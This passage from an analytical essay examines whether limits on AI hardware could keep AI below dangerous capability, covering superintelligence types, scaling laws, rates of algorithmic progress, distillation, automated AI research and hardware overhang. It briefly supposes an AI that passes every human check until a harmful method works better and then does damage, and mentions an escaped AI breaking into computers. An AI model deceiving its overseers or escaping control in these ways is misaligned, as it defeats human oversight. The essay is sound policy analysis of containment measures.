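Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that an AI with limited hardware could think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality. Bostrom distinguishes this from speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

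Slow hardware delays an answer but doesn't make it worse. A brilliant mathematician who thought at a tenth of the normal speed would still find the proof, but it would take ten times as long. Bostrom also thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A slow machine that reasoned very well might design a faster one.

The two are harder to separate in current AI models, because memory limits a model's size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score rises from 9 to 32 as the number of weights grows about elevenfold. Limiting memory would therefore lower the quality of the models programmers know how to build, even if some better program could do more with the same memory.

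Speed can also affect quality, because many models write long private notes before they answer. Artificial Analysis found that each of the four Qwen3.5 models wrote more than 230 million tokens to complete its tests, far more than the most advanced models did. At ten tokens per second, that would take almost nine months. A user with slow hardware would have to wait or ask the model to write shorter notes. But shorter notes aren't always worse. Lasn's largest model wrote ten out of ten small programs correctly in 51 seconds with notes turned off, but got only five right in 14 minutes with notes turned on.

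### One limit for many skills

No hardware limit could put a machine at human level in every skill, because skills need very different amounts of computing. Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head and speaks at about four tokens per second. The table shows roughly how fast a machine must be to match that person, with the balance model from Figure's robot for comparison.

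| Task | Pace | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | 1 every 30 seconds | 0.03 |
| Balancing, with Figure's System 0 | 1,000 cycles per second | 20 billion |
| Talking, with a model of 9 billion weights | 4 tokens per second | 72 billion |

A machine just fast enough to talk is about two trillion times as fast as it needs to be to match a person at multiplication. Slowing it to human speed at arithmetic would leave it unable to talk or stand. Cogliati's Commodore 64 has the same imbalance, since it can do about 750,000 multiplications in the 30 seconds a person needs for one but lacks the memory to hold an adult's vocabulary.

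Trazzi and Yampolskiy saw this problem and wanted a separate limit on the computing power available for mathematics. A general-purpose chip offers no simple way to impose one, because a language model uses multiplication for everything it does, including writing a poem. A model can also be bad at arithmetic even though its hardware is good at it. With notes turned off, the smallest Gemma 4 in Lasn's tests passed only 7 of 12 checks on arithmetic and logic, while the laptop running it did billions of correct multiplications. But it passed all 14 checks on using other programs, so it could probably use a calculator. Keeping its arithmetic at human level would therefore require a software rule that denies it access to one.

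The reading group on Bostrom's book discussed whether having many separate abilities makes an AI easier or harder to stunt. One member said that a stimulant affects the brain's many systems unevenly and has unwanted effects, while a sedative reliably slows all of them. By analogy, he recommended slowing all communication inside the AI. That would slow the machine but leave its skills as uneven as before.

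Another member preferred to limit individual skills by forbidding subjects such as explosives, chip design and programming languages. He thought an AI kept ignorant of these would make an excellent service robot and would not know how to break into computers if it escaped. A third member doubted that anyone could remove programming in this way, since an understanding of structure is probably part of general intelligence.

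Limiting individual skills also requires a detailed description of human ability. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argued in 2018 that describing human limits completely would be as hard as passing the Turing test, because it means knowing which questions a person can answer in a given time. In 2020 they asked researchers to collect measurements of human limits in one place, and said that such data did not exist for many tasks.

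### A limit that keeps out the wrong machines

Cogliati argues in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* that a lower hardware limit could be more dangerous than a higher one, even though a regulator unsure where the danger begins would naturally choose a low limit. Let A be the least hardware that can run any AGI, and E the least that can run an ethical one, meaning an AGI that can correctly choose actions that don't harm others. An ethical AGI is an AGI, so E can't be lower than A. Cogliati thinks E is probably higher, because programmers could make an ethical AGI smaller by deleting the parts that work out what belongs to others and letting it take whatever it wants. A legal limit between A and E would therefore allow enough hardware for an AGI, but not enough for an ethical one.

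The argument concerns what an AGI would be like if someone built one. The total risk also depends on whether anyone does:

risk = chance that someone builds an AGI × chance that it is unethical

Cogliati accepts that more computing power makes an AGI more likely. For illustration, he supposes a 10 per cent chance of surviving a superintelligence created at random. If that means an AGI built under a high limit has a 90 per cent chance of being unethical, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds one, the risk of an unethical AGI is 45 per cent. Under a lower limit inside the gap, every AGI is unethical, so the risk equals the chance that someone builds one. On these numbers, the lower limit makes people safer if it cuts that chance by more than a tenth, from 50 per cent to below 45 per cent.

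One commenter thought the gap made no difference because a superintelligence created at random would have an infinitesimal chance of being good. If so, the second factor is close to 1 wherever the limit is set, and lowering the limit can only help. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati agrees that his argument would not matter in that case.

Another commenter objected that E changes as researchers learn more. Perhaps an ethical AGI would now need a thousand times as much hardware as the simplest AGI, but better methods of examining the inside of a model could cut that to twice as much. A ban would then be useful by giving researchers time. Cogliati replied that E was meant as a physical constant, the least hardware that would be enough with any technology, and admitted that it may be impossible to determine.

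A wider gap also makes a regulator more likely to set a limit that falls inside it. Suppose the gap lies somewhere between 10^13 and 10^21 FLOP/s, the range of the brain estimates, and the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. If E is a thousand times A, the gap covers three of the eight powers of ten, so the chance of hitting it is about 38 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent if E is twice A.

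Cogliati allows that E could equal A, leaving no gap, if ethics is easy to add to an AGI or if every AGI works it out more or less automatically. An AGI might also be safe without being ethical, if people did the ethical reasoning for it. A member of the reading group proposed an AI that makes a small improvement, then stops and waits for instructions. This would take hardly any additional hardware. Others replied that stopping for checks would slow the work down, and that such an AI might pass every check until a harmful method worked better, then do the damage before the next one.

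## Better software on the same hardware

Any estimate of how much hardware is safe depends on the software assumed to run on it. Alibaba's Qwen models nearly doubled their score in one generation at about the same size, so a memory limit that allowed the old model would also allow the new one. Premise 5 is that such improvements do not undo a hardware limit.

### What a tenfold cut would cost

The case for a hardware limit starts from a well-tested regularity: with a given method, a model's error falls predictably as its training compute grows. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, or loss, is high when it gives a low probability to the tokens that really come next. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula for the loss, which researchers call a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start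 from the same formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants, which researchers find by training many models and fitting the formula to the results. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is from having too little text.

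Training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP). For each token, each weight requires about two operations to make the prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the weight. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer with a tenth of that compute must use fewer weights, less text, or both.

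The published constants are a poor basis for working out the cost. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce one of the three methods in the 2022 paper and found that rounding had biased its constants. A simpler version of the law avoids them. If the developer divides the compute well between weights and text, the part of the error above E is proportional to:

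compute^(−γ)

A tenfold cut in compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^γ. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured γ as 0.093 in small experiments and quoted 0.154 from the 2022 paper. With these values, a tenfold cut raises the reducible error by 24 to 43 per cent.

To see what this means for ability, one needs a scale that covers many skills. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among models built with the same method and data, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

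score = k × ln(compute) + b

The paper's average value for k is 0.168, so a tenfold cut lowers a model's score by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 points. That is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The best models were gaining 0.55 points a year, so the cut would set a developer back by about eight months. The paper also converts scores into the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. A loss of 0.39 points makes those tasks about a quarter as long.

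Extra compute also helps after training, when a model can use it to write longer notes before it answers, or to produce several answers and keep the best one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new methods of this kind improve capabilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that the first models trained to reason before answering gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. A limit on all hardware would therefore weaken the model and reduce the compute available for each answer.

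### Measuring software progress

All of these costs assume that the methods stay the same. To include better methods, researchers count them as additional hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date

Suppose a result that used to take 10^26 FLOP now takes 10^24. Someone who can use 10^24 FLOP then has an effective compute of 10^26, measured by the old methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth from better chips, greater spending and better algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A hardware limit could stop the growth from chips and spending, but better algorithms would still raise effective compute.

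The best-known estimate of how fast methods improve, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known errors on standard texts. They added the publication year to the scaling law by assuming that each year of progress multiplied the effective number of weights and the effective amount of text by constant factors. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which most writers round to 3. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that improves its reasoning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar rate for image recognition, a halving every 9 months.

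The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues uses their combined scale. Software and compute improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. To do so, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share the same data and methods and differ mainly in compute. Each family gives a value for k, which measures how much the score rises with compute. Once k is known, b measures how good any other model's methods are. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The range is 1 to 50, mainly because the families give different values of k. Llama 2 implies a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. The central estimate also implies that models would gain about 0.3 points a year with no increase in training compute, which is more than half the actual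 rate of progress.

The highest figures are for catching up with a result that someone has already achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute used so far to train a model that reaches each score on Artificial Analysis's index. From 2023 to 2025, this amount fell each year by a median factor of 16, or about 60 by a weighted average. The author's overall estimate was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

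One reason to doubt the average is that one band of scores showed a fall of about 30,000 times a year. In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic also argued that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. Newer models may also need less training partly because they do more calculation for each answer. But the critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress. In its own review of the evidence, Epoch AI guesses the gain is about 10 times a year, and probably between 2 and 50.

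### How long a fixed cap lasts

These rates can be used to estimate how long a cap on training compute would keep a present-day ability out of reach. Let R be the compute the ability now requires, divided by the cap, and let g be the yearly gain from better software. After t years, the requirement has fallen to R/g^t times the cap. It meets the cap when g^t = R, so:

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

Suppose the ability now takes 500 times as much compute as the cap allows, as would a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in one draft treaty. The last column of the table shows how much time the regulator gains by lowering the cap tenfold.

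| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years until the ability fits under the cap | Extra years from a cap ten times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

A stricter cap gains so little time because the requirement falls by a constant factor each year. To keep the ability out of reach permanently, a regulator would have to lower the cap just as fast, to a sixth of its level every year on the 2025 estimate.

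*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that small, unmonitored groups of chips will eventually be enough to train dangerous models, and that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough. An RTX 4090 that spends 40 per cent of its time calculating does about 10^21 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is 100,000 times too large for it. By the formula, that gap would close in about ten years if software became 3 times as efficient each year, or in about six years if it became 6 times as efficient. This estimate ignores the card's small memory, which makes training a large model much harder.

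The formula assumes the yearly gain stays constant and is as large for runs under the cap as for the runs researchers measured. It also assumes researchers keep working on better methods and share them. It doesn't account for any change in the pace of research if AI systems do more of it.

The faster rates also depend on the existence of larger models, which a team that is catching up can learn from. Under a worldwide cap, teams could still learn from today's large models unless the owners deleted them. But nobody could legally train larger ones, so the catch-up rates might not apply to abilities beyond today's.

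### New programs on old computers

Chess offers a more direct test, because one can give a modern program the computing power of an old machine and count its wins. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 specially made chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, a user called hippke asked how small a computer would have been enough with better software. ("Hardware overhang" means that more hardware is available than the existing software can use well.)

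Hippke simulated old computers by limiting how many positions the chess program Stockfish 8 could examine, then working out which old processors could have examined that many in the time allowed. He first estimated that Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer with a 100 megahertz processor. His 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors instead of general speed ratings, and moved the date to 1997. The desktop chess programs of the time did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

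The follow-up also shows how the same program's strength depends on computing power. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points in their games.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 |
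| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Kasparov's rating was about 2,850, so Stockfish 8 could match him with about one two-hundredth of its original computing power. The first three halvings of its computing power lowered its rating by only 62 points, but the last three lowered it by 813. Only a very strict limit would have kept this program behind people.

In the 2020 experiment, the modern program's advantage also shrank on very slow computers from the 1980s. hippke guessed that on slow machines, better chess software would never make up for more than a 1,000-fold difference in hardware. Programs that use neural networks, as current AI models do, were less suited to old processors. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach the same strength, and some networks were probably too large for old machines to run.

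Hippke also ran the test in reverse. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that a 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version. That is a gain of only 1.5 times a year, far slower than the estimates for language models. At that rate, better software would make up for a hardware cap 500 times too small in about 14 years.

Results in other fields are mixed. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues reviews a study of programs that look for a combination of true and false values satisfying a long list of conditions. Programs from 2019 on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 neural network that reads handwritten digits and, without changing its size, cut its error rate by 60 per cent with modern training methods. But in a survey of more than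 100 families of algorithms, fewer than half had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, and many had hardly improved at all.

### Shrinking a finished model

Distillation and quantisation can both help to fit a capable model onto weak chips.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a training text contains the words "she poured the tea into the cup". In ordinary training, the model learns only from the fact that the last word was "cup". A teacher might give "cup" a probability of 60 per cent, "mug" 25 per cent and "pot" 10 per cent, and the student adjusts its weights to produce similar probabilities. Each example therefore provides more information, including which other words are plausible. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer weights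 and about 3 per cent of the training compute.

The 3 per cent does not include training the teacher. Distillation reduces the computing needed to copy an ability, but someone must first train the large model. It is therefore most useful for getting around a rule that limits the hardware in robots but not in data centres.

Quantisation rounds the model's weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block. If the factor is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as the whole number 2, which the program later turns back into 0.2. The rounding changes the model's answers slightly.

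Some recent models use even fewer bits per weight. The smaller version of PrismML's Bonsai uses less than 1.2, so there is little left to gain from reducing them further.

Better training can also reduce the number of weights needed for a given ability. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Qwen models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The older one has 72 billion weights. The newer one has 30 billion, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better in the tests. The older model needs 144 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, while the newer one needs about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on a single RTX 4090.

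The newer model writes many more tokens for each answer than the older one, and at the prices users paid, it cost more to run. It would most benefit a robot with little memory but plenty of time. The same post cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the total cost of running models at a given level of performance about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the evidence on running costs is thin, covering two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

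### Gains that need large training runs

The best reply in defense of hardware limits is that much of the measured progress in software depends on more hardware. If so, a cap on compute would also slow the software improvements that are expected to offset it.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of recent years. They measured how much more compute a model needed to reach the same error when they removed an improvement. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9, because they overlap. The total rose to about 76 when they included other studies' estimates for better data and a few other changes they had not tested. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000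 times from 2012 to 2023.

Most of the difference seems to come from one change of design. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time. The transformer, which replaced them, can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The advantage of the transformer grows with the size of the training run:

| Size of the training run | Compute an LSTM needs, compared with a transformer |
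|---|---|
| Small experiment, easy error target | 7.9 times |
| Small experiment, harder error target | 29 times |
| Typical large run of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 times |
| Typical large run of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times |

The last figure is for an early transformer, without later improvements. Another gain that depends on scale came in 2022, when developers learned they had been using too many weights and too little text. Correcting this cut the computation needed for a typical large training run in 2023 by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023, or 2.1 times a year. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be as low as 20 times.

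*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough training compute to use them. It concludes that even a leap in algorithm quality would then have a limited effect until developers gathered more compute.

Finding better methods may take a lot of compute too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A method that does best in large runs can look unremarkable in small ones, so researchers under a cap might try it once and abandon it.

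There are reasons to be cautious about this reply. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the estimates for 2023 assume that the same trends continue in runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but not conclusive. It points out that models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation for that improvement.

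Better data may help small training runs as well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 at small scale, and found that most of the improvement came from the data. The newer datasets are much larger and more carefully filtered, for example with a program that predicts which texts will improve a model. Someone with a small computer can download such a dataset without repeating the work that went into it.

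*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where it cut the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability by a factor of up to 8,000. Improvements shared by all developers accounted for only a factor of 7.5. The rest came from differences between developers and between individual models, so it would be available under a hardware cap only if the best methods became public.

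### How strict a limit would have to be

If software gains depend on scale, a cap lasts longer than the estimates in the erosion table. A cap 500 times too small would last 8.4 years if software improves efficiency 2.1 times a year, but about 23 years at the rate for runs of 10^16 FLOP, about 1.3 times a year.

The slow rate applies only to very small training runs, though. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be 100 million times larger than those runs, and larger than the typical large run of 2023, which used about 10^22 FLOP. It would therefore allow every gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. It might prevent people from discovering and using future methods that only work in runs above the cap. That could slow progress considerably, but people would keep the methods they already have.

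The reply is even weaker support for a limit on the chips inside robots, since developers could still find better methods in huge training runs and distil the results into a model that fits the legal chip. Under the scaling law, such a limit still gives some protection, because the legal chip can hold only so many weights. More training text reduces the third term of the formula but leaves A/N^α unchanged, so with a given method the error of a small model can't fall below E + A/N^α. A better method can lower that floor by an unknown amount.

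A hardware limit could hold permanently if gains from better software had a maximum and the limit were strict enough to allow for it. If hippke's guess about chess on slow machines is right, a computer that is now more than 1,000 times too slow to beat the world champion will never beat one. For language models, the gain from 2012 to 2023 was between about 3,000 and 22,000 times on the two estimates, and no maximum is in sight. A regulator who wanted a similar margin for the future would have to set the limit thousands of times below the hardware that looks dangerous now. Even a memory limit set a thousand times below the 15 gigabytes of the newer Qwen model would be 15 megabytes, less than Figure's robot needs for its balance controller alone.

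## Automated research under a limit, and what happens when it is lifted

People did nearly all the research behind the rates of software progress given so far. If AI systems took over that research, software might improve much faster on the same chips, and a hardware limit would lose its effect sooner. Lifting a limit creates a separate danger, because developers could suddenly use far more hardware.

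### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in 2025. The paper considers a world in which AI can do every task in AI software research while the amount of hardware stays constant, as it would under a strict limit. Better software makes the AI more productive at research, and it then produces still better software. If each round takes less time than the one before, Forethought calls the result a software intelligence explosion.

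A developer with enough chips to train a model can run many copies of it. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the same chips can generate three tokens in the time they took to train on one. Suppose training used 15 trillion tokens and lasted 100 days. The chips could then generate about 5.2 million tokens per second, if they spent as much of their time calculating as before. At 13 tokens, or roughly ten words, per second for each copy, that is 400,000 copies. Forethought also estimates hundreds of thousands. But the first systems able to replace researchers might be slow. If they needed thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

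Research also gets harder, because people find the easy improvements first. Forethought illustrates the contest between these two effects with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings take:

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, if research gets much harder | Months | Papers needed, if it gets slightly harder | Months |
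|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

When each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down. When it takes only one and a half times as many, progress speeds up. In theory, any number of doublings would then fit within eight months, but physical limits would slow progress at some point.

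The key quantity is the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It determines how the time per doubling changes:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for this one = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Below 1 progress slows, and above 1 it accelerates. Forethought supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month, compared with about six months for human researchers. The last column of the table below applies this to the earlier example of a training run 500 times too large for the legal cap. Fitting such a run under the cap takes about nine doublings, if the gains apply to training.

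| Return r | First five doublings (days) | Time for a 500-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 39 months |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 9 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | under 3 months |

Even in the slow case, progress is fast at first, with a gain of about 30 times in the first year. Forethought warns that anyone planning a pause in AI progress should allow for this, since a hardware freeze imposed when machines are already good enough to do AI research might still be followed by a year of progress at today's pace.

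Estimates of r vary by field. For image recognition, Epoch AI's median is 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimate is 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve lists of true-or-false conditions. Forethought guesses that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole, but lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing. Researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale, and a limit would stop them from reaching new scales.

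That range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that such an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

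### Why researchers need chips

Researchers test new methods by training models, which takes chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need for chips one of the strongest objections to a software-only intelligence explosion. A million AI researchers with no spare computers might produce many ideas but be unable to test them.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can substitute for chips. They can if careful thought replaces experiments, for instance by picking out the few that are worth running. If every idea needs a large test, researchers and chips are complements, and more researchers are about as useful as more drivers in a firm with one lorry. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In a standard formula with equal weight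 on the two inputs:

research output = (½ × chips^s + ½ × researchers^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens to research output when the number of researchers grows and the number of chips stays the same.

| Researchers | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, no number of researchers can do more than double the output, so a hardware limit would strongly restrain automated research. Progress could still accelerate without end if each discovery made the next one easier to find, but then a human team of constant size could have started the same acceleration by itself, which seems unlikely.

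*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the more computing per employee the firms added in response, the higher the estimate of σ. This method gave 2.58, which means that chips and researchers are good substitutes.

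They then repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing with the number of experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models. This time σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The results conflict because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. As the price of computing fell, firms spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. If firms spend a growing share of their budgets on something whose price is rising, they probably can't replace it with labour.

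Neither figure is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year, and some of the wages are guesses from job advertisements. The largest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, training computing therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate of σ depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

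Forethought answers the objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Forethought's reply is weaker if new methods must be tested on the best current models, because the same savings let developers train better models, and full-size experiments then need as much compute as before.

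Training time is another obstacle, since each new generation of models can take months to train. Developers could use part of every software gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute.

A limit might also change what researchers look for. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements help mainly in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests this may be because developers expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. Under a limit, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work on small machines. If that is the reason, the past dependence on scale is a poor guide to what research under a limit could achieve.

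Adding workers, whether human or AI, can't speed up some research. Sandberg wrote in 2010 that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten, because experiments take time and later ones depend on earlier results. People may also remain a bottleneck until AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this by assuming that better technology both makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. But it leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to tell whether a hardware limit would stop the process.

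Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, conclude that the debate rests on weak data and that experiments are the best way forward. A developer could, for example, give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare their results. That would be expensive, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

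### How strong the feedback was in 2026

The same paper, published in September 2026 by Tom Cunningham of the testing organisation METR and eight colleagues, tries to calculate whether AI's contribution to research is already enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The condition is that a product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to better software > 1

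The paper measures AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the combined scale in Ho et al. (2025). The paper puts the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

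The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the Claude model of February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point.

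However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Figures reported by the laboratories themselves suggest some kind of rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. It also said that its models made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and these figures show how much the developers use AI, which is easier to measure than how much faster their algorithms improve as a result.

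An acceleration might also be short. Suppose a training method has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. According to the paper, AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs faster, so progress could come in spurts that stop when the remaining work is harder to check. The machines would not necessarily be safe, because success at breaking into a computer is also easy to check.

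If a limit were imposed in 2026, runaway software progress would therefore probably not begin immediately. But for the proposal to work, the limit must hold for decades, and this evidence gives no reason to expect the feedback to stay weak that long.

### Hardware overhang

The danger when a limit ends comes from hardware overhang, which means having more hardware than the best software needs. Shulman and Sandberg discussed the idea in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), in response to forecasts that cheap processors would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compares two ways such an AI could arrive.

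If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They will be able to run only a few copies, and further progress will have to wait for more chips. If software is the last requirement, chips will have kept improving for years past the level needed, so whoever finds the right program can immediately run many copies of it, or one much faster copy. Sandberg concluded that such a late software breakthrough would be sudden and hard to prepare for.

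An overhang of this kind may already exist. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain. If so, the 100-megawatt site NVIDIA describes, with 40,000 Rubin chips, has the computing speed of 160,000 brains. Nobody has a program that uses the chips that well, and memory might be a tighter constraint, but a limit on new chips would leave the site running.

A legal limit can add to the overhang in two ways. If it restricts training but not chip manufacturing, chips accumulate, and developers could quickly switch them from permitted work to training. Researchers can also accumulate algorithms that are useful only in training runs larger than the law allows.

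### A five-year limit

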